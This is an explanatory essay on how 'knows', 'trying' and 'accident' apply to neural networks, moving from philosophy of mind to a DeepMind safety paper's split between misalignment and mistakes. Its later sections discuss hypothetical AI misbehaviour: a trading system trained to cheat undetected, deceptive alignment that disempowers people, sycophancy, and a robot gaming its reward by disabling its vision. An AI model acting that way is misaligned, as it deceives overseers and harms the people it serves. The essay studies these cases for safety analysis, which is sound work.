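# What "knows", "trying" and "accident" mean when said of neural networks

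## What the quotation marks around "knows" can mean

A statement such as "the model knew the answer was wrong" describes a computer program with a verb that speakers normally keep for people and animals. The program is usually an artificial neural network, which turns inputs into outputs through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Engineers adjust the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next, over a very large set of examples until the outputs are good enough, rather than writing its rules themselves. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further in conversation. Researchers say that these systems know facts, try to reach goals and do things by accident, often with quotation marks around the word, and they disagree about what such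 statements mean.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, it replies "Sydney", and someone remarks that the model knew this was wrong. The speaker may mean that the model answers "Canberra" on other occasions, such as when the user rephrases the question or asks for a check. The remark may instead be about what was happening inside the network. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) separates dispositional beliefs, which a person has even while asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. Chalmers suggests that a network's weights would encode dispositional beliefs, and the numbers it computes while running would encode occurrent ones. So the speaker could mean that the correct capital was somewhere in the weights but played no part in this reply, or that it was active when the network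 produced the wrong one, which comes close to an accusation of lying. The speaker might even mean that the model consciously experienced an awareness of the error, as a person would.

These claims need different evidence. Asking the chatbot ten rephrased questions gives evidence about what it does on other occasions, but leaves the other claims open. Most of the disagreement is between two readings of the vocabulary. On the behavioural reading, "knows", "trying" or "accident" describes what a system does, or would do, across a range of situations. On the internal-representation reading, such a word applies to a system only if a state inside it carries the relevant content and plays the right causal role.

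### Scare quotes

Scare quotes are quotation marks that signal a special or reserved sense of a word. Writers use them for quite different jobs.

Sometimes the quotation marks show that the writer is repeating other people's word without endorsing it, as "so-called" does in speech. In *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers, we will find*, a blog post about the vocabulary of computer science, Jessica recommends putting "so-called" or "fake" before "reasoning" when the word refers to the text that a model produces before its answer. A writer who uses quotation marks in this way makes no claim about whether the model reasons.

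Sometimes the writer is flagging a metaphor. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan gives the example "My phone thinks we're in the car park", which anyone can restate literally as "the phone's estimate of its position is a point in the car park". A literal restatement of "the model knew the answer was wrong" is much less clear, and people who agree that the sentence is a metaphor may still disagree about what the restatement should be.

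A writer can also use the marks to signal a technical sense, but then needs to define it, because otherwise no evidence can count for or against the sentence. Google DeepMind uses "know" in a technical sense in its work on AI safety. Another example is "belief\*", a term from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which Chalmers describes as an engineered version of belief that avoids questions about consciousness. Readers won't mistake the asterisk for irony, as they might with quotation marks.

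Quotation marks look the same whatever the writer means by them, so readers have to guess. Jessica complains that it has become hard to tell whether a human-sounding term is a convenient way to make predictions, a scientific claim or marketing. It helps to ask what would show the sentence to be false.

### The behavioural reading

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this reading its best-known form. He distinguished several ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's physical make-up, and someone who takes the design stance works from what it was designed to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs it ought to have, given what it has access to, and which goals it ought to have, and then expect it to do whatever would serve those goals if those beliefs were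 true. Almost any chess player can predict in this way that a chess program will take an undefended queen, though hardly anyone could predict the move from the circuits the program runs on.

Using the stance to predict behaviour doesn't commit anyone to a claim about minds. But Dennett also held that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably, in many circumstances, really is a believer. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, describes the idea in Dennett and Donald Davidson as a bold conjecture that there is no gap between the truth about what a subject believes and desires and our best judgements of it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates a pure version of the view, on which being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, from a supplemented version that adds background conditions, which can help answer counterexamples.

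John McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended the same habit on engineering grounds in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He called an ascription of belief to a machine legitimate when it conveys the same information as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. An engineer with the complete listing of a program could in principle work out its behaviour without mentioning belief, but McCarthy gives six reasons to mention it anyway. The engineer usually can't observe the program's current state, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow to be useful. Beliefs may support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would yield, they may be easier to understand than the listing, and they may be the best way to describe how one program differs from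 another. Finally, an engineer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief and only afterwards look up how the program stores it. All six reasons concern the limits of the person describing the program. McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, but he wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, never all together under the label "mind".

McCarthy also offered a definition of deliberate action that bears on "trying" and "by accident". A machine's output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. McCarthy evaluates "would have been different" within a simplified theory whose quantities can be changed separately. Suppose the theory contains the law *u* = *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), with *f*(1, 1, 1) = 3 and *f*(2, 1, 1) = 5, and that *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1. Then "if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5" is true in the theory,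 because the sentence means changing *x* and holding the others fixed. Someone could object that in the world itself, changing *x* would also have changed *y*. McCarthy argues that two ski instructors can settle whether a pupil would have stayed upright with bent knees because they share a theory of skiing. Researchers can run counterfactual tests on neural networks by rerunning a model with one feature of the situation changed, to see what its behaviour depends on.

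McCarthy, however, preferred structural definitions, which refer to a system's state, to behavioural ones, which refer to what it does or might do, and so was not a plain behaviourist. The proposed definition of belief uses a rule *B* that assigns sentences to the states of a machine *M* in a world *W*. *B* is a good rule if the beliefs it assigns agree with our ideas of what *M* would believe. The beliefs therefore belong to inner states, but the standard for assigning them comes from interpretation.

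### The internal-representation reading

Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher of mind, thought that having a belief takes more than being predictable from outside. As Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) summarise his account in *Deflating Deflationism*, to believe something is to have an internal state with that thing as its content and with the causal powers that common sense gives to beliefs. For example, a belief that Canberra is the capital should combine with a desire to visit the capital and lead the believer to buy a ticket to Canberra. *AI Wellbeing* calls the general view representationalism and locates belief "inside the head" of the believer.

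Fodor's account needs an explanation of how a state gets its content. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) started from probability. A signal carries the information that *s* is *F* when the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. In this sense, tree rings carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. But carrying information is not enough for belief, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) also maintains, and one reason is that beliefs can be false.

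In the stock example, flies cause a certain neural state in a frog, and bees occasionally cause it too. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee", and the frog makes no mistake when it responds to a bee. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to say that the state means what it has the function of detecting, because evolution or a learning process selected it to do so. Millière and Buckner find that theories of content have converged on two conditions. The information condition requires that the state reliably carry information about the feature it is supposed to represent. The use condition requires that the system's later processing use this information, so that changing the state would change the behaviour in an intelligible way.

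Researchers can test both conditions in a neural network because they can read and overwrite the numbers inside it. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. They vary with the input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", even though the noun just before it is singular. To find out whether a model represents the subject as singular or plural, researchers collect sentences with known subjects, record the activations at some layer and train a probe to sort singular from plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information.

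Information that a probe finds in a model's activations might have no effect on the output, so the next step is to intervene by deliberately changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Lasri and colleagues (2022), whose work Millière and Buckner cite, erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using the information. The same tools can help to trace an error. Suppose a model prints a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural" there, and pushing the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, the error probably came from a wrong internal record. If the probe reads "singular", the error more likely arose later in the processing. Millière and Buckner caution that such tests do not by themselves establish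 that the internal state can be correct or incorrect about anything, which also requires a theory of the state's function.

Another source of evidence, which needs no access to activations, is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before an answer or action. This text cannot be assumed to be a transcript of the computation. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that training on invalid or nonsensical steps can even improve performance. If a model writes "the capital is really Canberra" in its chain of thought and then answers "Sydney", that is suggestive, but the chain of thought is also an output that somebody has to interpret.

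### Block's lookup table

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behaviour alone could never make something intelligent. Programmers write and store every sensible typed conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all the lines exchanged so far and prints the next one. Its replies are as good as the programmers could make them. Block concluded that the machine itself has no intelligence, and that the intelligence in the replies is the programmers'. A defender of the internal-representation reading can say this is because each conversation has its own entry, so no single state in the table stands for Australia and gets used whether the topic is flights, time zones or cricket.

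Behaviourists often answer that nobody will ever build the lookup table because it would be too large. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, which would make about 2<sup>1000</sup>, or 10<sup>301</sup>, plausible English texts a thousand letters long. An hour of typing runs to many thousands of letters, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Any real machine that talks this well must therefore reuse the same stored material across very many conversations, which is a good part of what people mean by knowing things. They conclude that behaviour is excellent evidence about what is inside the machine, and in practice perhaps all the evidence anyone needs.

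Block anticipated the objection that nobody could build the machine. The dispute is over what intelligence is, so an example can count even if it can't be built. The behaviourist might then point out that the reading covers what a system would do in other situations, including the sixty-first minute, for which the table has no entry. But Block can lengthen the table, and human lives are finite too, so this reply doesn't help much. The behaviourist could instead add a condition that rules out brute storage. The theory would then classify the machine correctly, but only by relying on a fact about the machine's insides, which it was supposed to do without.

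Actual language models are not Block machines. Millière and Buckner note that these models memorise some of their training text word for word, but have limited capacity to do so and also produce text that appears nowhere in it. A milder version of the worry still applies. A model that has processed thousands of similar problems may succeed by interpolating between them, and then fail when somebody rewords the question.

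### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to describe what a chatbot does without first settling whether it really believes anything. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something, under a suitable scheme of interpretation. A chatbot that answers "Canberra" for nine out of ten phrasings of the question plausibly has a quasi-belief that Canberra is the capital. Interpretivists define belief itself by the same condition, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term and takes no position on whether a system that meets it has real beliefs. Concluding that quasi-beliefs are not real beliefs would need a separate argument.

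Chalmers admits that a system needs little to have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has some about the layout of the apartment if it carries a map. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that this standard is too easy to meet, since by it ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, had a quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon also objects that a single instruction to play a villain can invert a model's quasi-beliefs, and would call what is left a prediction about a context and not a psychological state.

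The objection that quasi-beliefs are too easy to attribute seems misplaced, since a word meant to be neutral ought to apply widely. Instability is a more serious objection, but the definition partly accounts for it. Where the behaviour is incoherent, no interpretation fits and there is no quasi-belief. In other cases, a core of consistent behaviour may be enough. The main limitation is that quasi-belief doesn't help answer questions about mechanism, such as whether a representation of the correct capital was active while the chatbot printed "Sydney".

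### Shanahan's warning and a reply

Shanahan wants researchers who use words like "knows" and "believes" to keep reminding themselves how the systems work. In the paper's main example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. Alice then asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might fairly say that Bob and BOT both knew. But Bob expects his answer to affect what Alice believes, and he could check it in a book or ask somebody else. BOT continues a text that begins with a hidden preamble, which sets up a dialogue between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent, and ends with Alice's question. The model supplies words that are likely to come next.

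Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A model can predict just as reliably that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact that could be known. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, though nobody thinks an encyclopedia knows where Burundi is.

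Shanahan's charge of a category mistake applies only to the bare model. He thinks the idea of belief at least makes sense for the whole system around it, and he allows that some such system could in principle be said to have beliefs. He also regards the intentional stance as harmless so long as everyone remembers that it is shorthand. He denies that BOT has beliefs because it has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words, but that argument was about the simple dialogue systems of 2022. A present-day coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and rewrites the program has some access of this kind, though it is debatable whether it has enough.

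Grzankowski and colleagues use "deflationism" for the view that all talk of mentality in language models is misplaced, and they answer two arguments for it. One is the robustness strategy. When a model solves a problem but fails on a trivial variation, the critic concludes that it never had the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this follows only if lacking the ability best explains the failure. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters, so the failure resembles a limit of perception. People make odd mistakes too. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it was Noah's Ark, and nobody infers that they can't reason.

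People who use the etiological strategy argue from the cause of a model's output. They say the model is only predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), so belief has nothing left to explain. Shanahan's contrast between Bob and BOT contains some of this reasoning. The argument works only if the explanation by prediction competes with the explanation by belief and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both. An account of someone's neurons does not normally replace an account of the person's reasons. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a task in logic. And "it predicts the next token" fits any output, so it does not help forecast which tasks a model will get right, but an explanation in terms of some mental ability does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the step from how a model learned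 to a claim about everything it does.

Grzankowski and colleagues replace deflationism with "modest inflationism", the view that everyday practice gives a defeasible reason to ascribe knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, if these states are understood in an undemanding way. They use "F-belief", after Fodor, for a lean kind of belief, a state that has the right content and causal role but lacks the self-awareness or emotional texture of many human beliefs. They also think that people should take talk of a model's mental states literally unless there is a more plausible account of its meaning. Reading such talk literally would make many scare quotes unnecessary.

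The paper considers the objection that if "belief" now means F-belief, it seems trivial to say that a system meeting the conditions for F-belief has beliefs. It answers that the conditions pick out a real mental kind and are not arbitrary. That may be right, but arguments from how people talk can't settle whether a particular network meets the conditions. The paper is persuasive against some quick dismissals of machine belief, but it leaves the case of the chatbot and "Sydney" to be settled by probing the network.

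### Accident, mistake and luck

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who studied ordinary language, distinguished "by mistake" from "by accident" in a 1956 lecture, "A Plea for Excuses". In his example, your donkey and your neighbour's graze in the same field. You decide to shoot yours, but the donkey you aim at and kill turns out to be your neighbour's. You shot it by mistake, because you hit the animal you aimed at but were wrong about which donkey it was. If you correctly aim at your own, but the animals move as you fire and your neighbour's falls, you shot it by accident, because something came between your aim and the result.

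A mistake, in Austin's sense, needs a false belief, and an accident needs an aim that something could frustrate. Both conditions are contentious for software. If a coding agent deletes a folder of valuable data because its notes list the folder as temporary, that looks like a mistake. If the agent's command names the right folder, but another program swaps the folder names at that instant, the deletion looks like an accident. On the behavioural reading, a counterfactual test could support either description. One would correct the notes, or stop the other program, and see whether the data survive. On the internal-representation reading, one would also want to find the false record, or the aim, inside the network. Google DeepMind's safety researchers use "mistake" more broadly, for harm that a system causes without knowing that it would, which covers both Austin's mistakes and his accidents.

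People also say "by accident" of successes, as when a guess turns out to be right. In these cases someone intended the outcome but chance brought it about, as when a blindfolded shooter hits the right donkey. This differs from the accident in which the wrong donkey dies, because nobody intended that outcome.

Most philosophers hold that luck of the blindfolded kind excludes knowledge. *Are language models rational?* uses a common account, on which knowledge is belief that is true and especially well supported. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Bertrand Russell had earlier given the example of someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. The person's belief about the time is true, and clocks are normally reliable, but the person could easily have been wrong, since the same glance a few minutes later would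 have produced a false belief. If we call people knowers partly to mark them as reliable, someone whose belief is true by luck doesn't count as a knower. On Dretske's account, the person doesn't know the time because knowledge is belief caused by information, and the stopped hands carry no information about the time.

Some kinds of luck do not prevent knowledge. A person who learns a secret by happening to pass an open door knows the secret, because luck gave them the evidence but did not make the belief based on it true. Stephen Hetherington dissents from the usual view, arguing that people in situations like the clock-watcher's do have knowledge, though of a poor grade.

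On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a language model that guesses gets ten in a row right about once in a million attempts, so a long run of correct answers rules out plain guessing, but not a shortcut. If whoever set the test tended to put the correct option third, a model could score well by choosing the third option, and its correct answer about Australia would have nothing to do with Australia. Shuffling the options is a simple counterfactual test that would expose this, and it doesn't require access to the network's activations.

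### Why consciousness stays open

Neither reading requires the system to have subjective experience. An interpretivist who ascribes beliefs from behaviour need not mention experience. Fodor's conditions concern content and causal role, and probes and interventions test for information and its use. A state could have all of these without any feeling. Chalmers proposes a broad class of "generalized propositional attitudes", which includes a thermostat's representation of the temperature and its target, partly so that researchers can study what systems represent and aim at without first deciding whether they have minds.

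Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model's statement that it is aware can plausibly be explained without supposing that it has experiences, because its training text is full of people's descriptions of their own. They resist this form of argument in the case of belief. They also advise greater caution about consciousness in general, because many theorists think it requires a high degree of integration, emotional sensitivity and self-awareness, which are hard to establish even in animals with sophisticated cognition.

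## A safety definition that puts "know" in quotation marks

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a plan for preventing artificial general intelligence (AGI) from severely harming humanity. AGI here means AI that performs as well as very skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan separates harm that an AI system causes knowingly from harm it causes unknowingly, so the researchers had to define what it means for a neural network to know something. Their definition is close to the internal-representation reading, but it counts far more as knowledge than Fodor or Dretske would have.

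The paper sorts risks into four areas, which can overlap. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm that its developer does not want. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system produces a fairly short series of outputs without knowing that they will cause harm the developer did not intend. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out, unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. In episode 45 of a podcast on AI safety (Filan, 2025), co-author Samuel Albanie said that the main benefit of these areas is to organise countermeasures, since stopping a malicious user takes different methods from correcting a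 system's goals.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" without quotation marks in the paper's opening summary, though they warn in a footnote that this relies on "a very expansive notion" of knowing. In section 4.2 they put "know" in quotation marks and define it, so readers can check what counts as knowing.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

The definition depends on the reasons for an output, meaning the factors that led to it. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, and Shah and colleagues infer that such a factor must be present in the system, its training process or both. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. In their example, a system tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral. The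 joke is a mistake because the harm depends on the funeral, which nobody had told the system about.

A language model can "know" about a reason for its output without being able to put it into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe to predict that factor from the model's activations. The probe need not exist, and the definition does not depend on how reliable current probes are. Shah and colleagues compare such factors to a person's unconscious biases. A manager may favour applicants with a certain accent, sincerely deny it and go on hiring them. If knowing a factor required being able to report it, the manager would have an excuse, and the same excuse would cover a language model that describes itself poorly.

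The definition also treats factors present only in a system's training as belonging to the system. Shah and colleagues divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training, such as bad data or a badly designed reward, and flawed cognition, such as beliefs or internal goals that arose in some other way, for example through the learning method's built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others. They admit the two categories can be hard to separate.

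An imaginary AI stock trader shows why training matters. During training, the system is rewarded for making money and penalized if its overseers catch it trading on inside information, so the system that scores best may be one that cheats without being caught. Training might even select a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent ones. In everyday speech, that belief would be a good reason to deny that the system knowingly did wrong. If the definition covered only what the network now contains, the fraud could therefore count as a mistake rather than misalignment. Counting the training process avoids this problem, because the rewards for undetected fraud are still a factor behind the trades. Shah and colleagues also suggest that part of the network might track whether an action will get caught. If researchers found that part with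 a probe, it would cast doubt on whether the belief was honest.

### What a biased loan system "knows"

Some systems that help to decide on loans have rejected a disproportionate number of applicants from minority groups. Shah and colleagues suggest, as the intrinsic reason, a part of the model that changes the evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. (Records of past discrimination in the training data would also be an obvious incorrect input, though they don't list it.) The network might well contain a clear record of this status, or of a stand-in such as a postcode. But a plain loan-scoring program may contain nothing about harm, or about the bank that built it and the bank's intentions. Under the short definition, it could hardly cause harm knowingly, but it is misaligned under the longer one because the factor is in the network and the designers would not endorse it.

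The short definition seems to require the system to know that its decision will do harm the developer doesn't want. The longer one requires only that the factor behind the decision be present in the system or its training, and leaves people to judge whether that factor is acceptable. This is a much weaker condition, and "knowingly" is a misleading word for it.

Well-informed readers tend to lose the qualification. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, a detailed and often admiring commentary, Zvi describes misalignment as bad behaviour "on purpose" and mistakes as bad behaviour "by accident". In the podcast, Filan summed up misalignment as the model knowingly doing a bad thing, and Albanie accepted this as a good high-level summary, with slight nuances. The paper's overview makes such readings more likely by naming "The AI is an adversary" as the key driver of misalignment. Jack Clark, a co-founder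 of the rival AI company Anthropic, asked people to imagine Ford listing "Car as an adversary" among the long-term issues with its automobiles. The longer definition of misalignment also covers a loan-scoring program, which is no more an adversary than a car is.

Shah and colleagues need a stronger sense of "know" for deceptive alignment, the risk that worries them most. In deceptive alignment, a system pursues a long-term goal that differs from what people want, knows that it differs, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They write "knows" without quotation marks here, and an unnoticed bias in the training data would clearly not count as this kind of knowledge.

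Their example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, falls between the loan program and the deceiver. In a study they cite, a user asks an AI assistant to comment on an argument and mentions liking or disliking it. The assistant's evaluation agrees with the user's view 80% of the time. Shah and colleagues suggest that human raters had favored answers that matched their own opinions. They also suggest that part of the model infers the user's sentiment, which then influences the evaluation.

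Researchers can detect this factor without a probe by keeping the argument the same and changing only the user's stated opinion. If the model's evaluation changes, the opinion was among the reasons for it. The definition concerns what is inside the system, but this outside test is good evidence about the inside, since a model can't respond to an opinion that doesn't affect its activations.

Zvi thinks people should not tie misalignment too closely to a system's intrinsic reasons, as opposed to its outputs and results. He would call an AI misaligned if it would do misaligned things, which is the behavioural reading. For the loan program, judging by reasons and judging by behaviour need not give different answers. A single rejection looks the same whether it came from a low income or from the applicant's ethnicity, but a large set of matched applications would reveal the difference. The two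 approaches can differ when a system behaves well in every test that anyone has thought of. Overseers can't observe what it would do in other situations, and looking for bad reasons inside it gives them another way to find out.

### Informed oversight

The case for such a broad notion of knowing depends on which countermeasures would work, because Shah and colleagues group risks that way. If a harmful factor is in the system or its training, overseers could in principle find it there. Examining the system would not reveal that a user is at a funeral, so somebody has to look at the circumstances in which people use it.

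The remedy depends on a principle called informed oversight. If the overseers knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to endorse the output, they would never endorse a misaligned one, because they would know about any bad intrinsic reason behind it. In the paper's example, a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, and the overseer asks it to describe the main ones. If the system answers honestly, the overseer learns about them. If it decides to hide them, that decision is part of its cognition, so a fully informed overseer would know about it.

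This argument would fail if "know" had a narrow meaning. Overseers who learned only what a system could state about itself would miss the loan program's bias and might miss the trader's fraud. Shah and colleagues therefore count all the information in the system as what it "knows", even rules of thumb that it acquired in training and could never explain.

Even this doesn't cover side effects that the system has no record of. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that designs a novel compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, which they compare to ice-nine, a form of water in a Kurt Vonnegut story that is solid at ordinary temperatures and solidifies any water it touches. The harm comes from the chemistry, and if an overseer asked the system about side effects, it could honestly answer that it knows of none. Shah and colleagues would generally class such a case as a mistake. johnswentworth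 (2022) had already stated this limitation in the title of a blog post, *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*.

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan, so it matters which cases count as mistakes. They expect more capable systems and ordinary safety engineering to deal with them. Developers can, for example, release a system in stages or pass its actions through a "shield" that checks them before they take effect. Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and most plausible in military uses and in research that produces dangerous technologies. The broad sense of "know" is the cautious choice, because a narrow sense would have put biased and self-deceived systems in the category that the plan sets aside.

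It also makes oversight harder, because the more a system counts as knowing, the more its overseers have to find out. Shah and colleagues hope to get help from AI, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. Zvi thinks this is hopeless. He describes language models as "vibe and correlation machines at heart" and thinks it's crazy to suppose anyone could write down all the relevant correlations for people to read. He seems right that overseers can't know everything a large network contains, but partial knowledge might still let them catch the loan program's bias, which is a single factor with a large effect. Shah and colleagues call their approach tractable in principle but say they don't know whether it will be effective.

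### Glue on pizza

Whether the definition makes nearly everything in a network "known" depends on which part of the paper one applies. The definition of misalignment is about reasons for an output, and a network can encode much that is not a reason for anything it does. Suppose the loan program's activations record whether an applicant filled in the form in capital letters. If researchers erase that record and every decision stays the same, the capitals were not a reason for any of them. Researchers need an intervention as well as a probe to find this out.

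In the discussion of informed oversight, however, the system "knows" all the information in it, including the capital letters. This broad definition causes few problems there, since overseers who learn too much lose only time. It causes more problems if we use it to decide whether a particular harm was a mistake.

As a present-day example of a mistake, Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, because it had failed to recognise sarcasm. A probe of the same system would very likely find the information that glue is not food, since even a modest language model can say that people shouldn't eat glue. If all the information in a system counts as known, the system knew that glue was inedible and recommended it anyway, which doesn't look like a mistake. But we ordinarily say that people who fall for the question about Moses and the Ark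 have made a mistake, even though they know it was Noah. In Chalmers's terms, their belief about Noah was dispositional and did not become occurrent when they needed it.

The wording about reasons gives a better result at first. The system gave the advice because it treated a joke as sincere, and the fact that glue isn't food was not among its reasons. It's less clear whether treating the joke as sincere was an intrinsic reason. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so they presumably see an absence here, the failure to detect sarcasm. But that absence can also be described as a feature of the system, a tendency to treat web pages as sincere, which came from training and which no designer would endorse. In the sycophancy example, Shah and colleagues themselves list an absence under flawed cognition, that the model isn't evaluating whether the argument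 is correct. If failing to evaluate an argument can be an intrinsic reason, it's hard to see why failing to evaluate a recipe can't be one. Including the training process makes the problem worse, because almost every error a network makes has some explanation in how it was trained.

One possible fix is to ask whether the system was using the particular fact that made its output harmful when it produced that output. In the glue case, researchers would probe for a record that the source was joking, or that the pizza would be inedible, while the system was composing its answer. If they found neither, the advice was a mistake. If they found one, and something else had overridden it, such as a learned habit of always giving a confident answer, the advice was misaligned. This narrow test might suit someone investigating a single incident, but it would not count the trader that has forgotten its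 frauds as misaligned, so it can't replace the broad test for every purpose.

The funeral joke is a clearer case, because the system was never told about the funeral. It would be less clear if the user had asked for help with a eulogy an hour earlier. A simple test is to mention the funeral. If the model still tells the joke, missing information was not the whole explanation.

In the compound example, it is unclear how much "in principle" allows. Suppose the system could have worked out the destructive property from the chemistry it had learned, but only with a week of computation that it never did. In one sense it could have predicted the harm, but a probe would find no record of the property because the system had not computed it. People do not know every theorem that follows from axioms they accept, and by the same reasoning this case should still count as a mistake. It does under the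 probe criterion but not under the phrase about what a system could in principle predict, so it seems better to follow the probe criterion where the two conflict. As systems become more capable, they could foresee more harms by computing for longer. We might call a person negligent for failing to do so, but Shah and colleagues have no separate category for a system that should have known.

### "Trying" and "accident"

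Earlier safety researchers made these distinctions in other words. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, called an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. His model was a human assistant who wants to help but may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. Such errors don't make the assistant less aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys you apples, believing you like them, is still aligned even if you prefer oranges. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano called this property "intent alignment" and contrasted a system that has it with one that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

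Christiano's definition and DeepMind's give similar results for the apples and the compound, because in both cases the problem is that the system lacks a fact. The definitions can differ on the trader, because a system that has forgotten its frauds and sincerely aims to serve its firm within the law might be trying to do what its operators want. It is doubtful whether the loan program is trying to do anything.

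Christiano conceded that the definition was extremely imprecise and that it was unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. One can't simply equate a system's motive with the objective that training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but that doesn't mean people are trying to maximise it. An intrinsic reason is easier to investigate than a motive, because researchers can at least start with probes and training records. The drawback is that the loan program and the schemer end up in the same category.

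"Accident" is an even older category of AI risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, used the word for unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. "Unintended" here means unintended by the designer. An accident happens when a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results, regardless of what the machine knows or wants.

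*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrated this with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that gets the job done faster, or put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways to mop. If its reward depends on finding no mess, it might disable its own vision. These are all accidents in the 2016 sense, but Shah and colleagues would put them in different categories. Disabling its vision is specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward or other instructions. They count this as one of two sources of misalignment. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an unintended goal that fitted its training but leads it to do the wrong thing in new situations. The wet mop looks like a mistake, provided that the robot had no record of what water does to electrical outlets. *Concrete Problems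 in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original problems with real-world cases to find aspects that the 2016 taxonomy leaves out.

By 2019 many people divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described accidents as harms from systems "behaving in unintended ways", such as a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its environment. They objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to a malicious user or a careless engineer. They proposed adding a structural perspective. For example, some historians argue that Europe's railways helped bring about the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Yet the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. Allan Dafoe also co-wrote the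 DeepMind paper, which keeps structural risk as a category and splits much of what used to be called "accident" into misalignment and mistakes. The developer did not intend the harm in either case, and the two differ in what the system "knew".

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable when developers may have failed to take an obvious risk seriously. For Krueger, a known side effect is not an accident. Some commenters disagreed. Steven Byrnes pointed out that someone who drives with closed eyes on a dare can still accidentally crash into a shop. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, thought that "accident" tends to assign blame when a company has released a product, and gave the example of Boeing and the 737 MAX. They were all arguing about what the people responsible knew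 or should have known, which the distinction between misalignment and mistakes does not address. Even if a company had ample warning that its chatbot repeats jokes as cooking advice, the glue on the pizza could still count as the system's mistake.

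## Does a network trained on Othello moves know the board?

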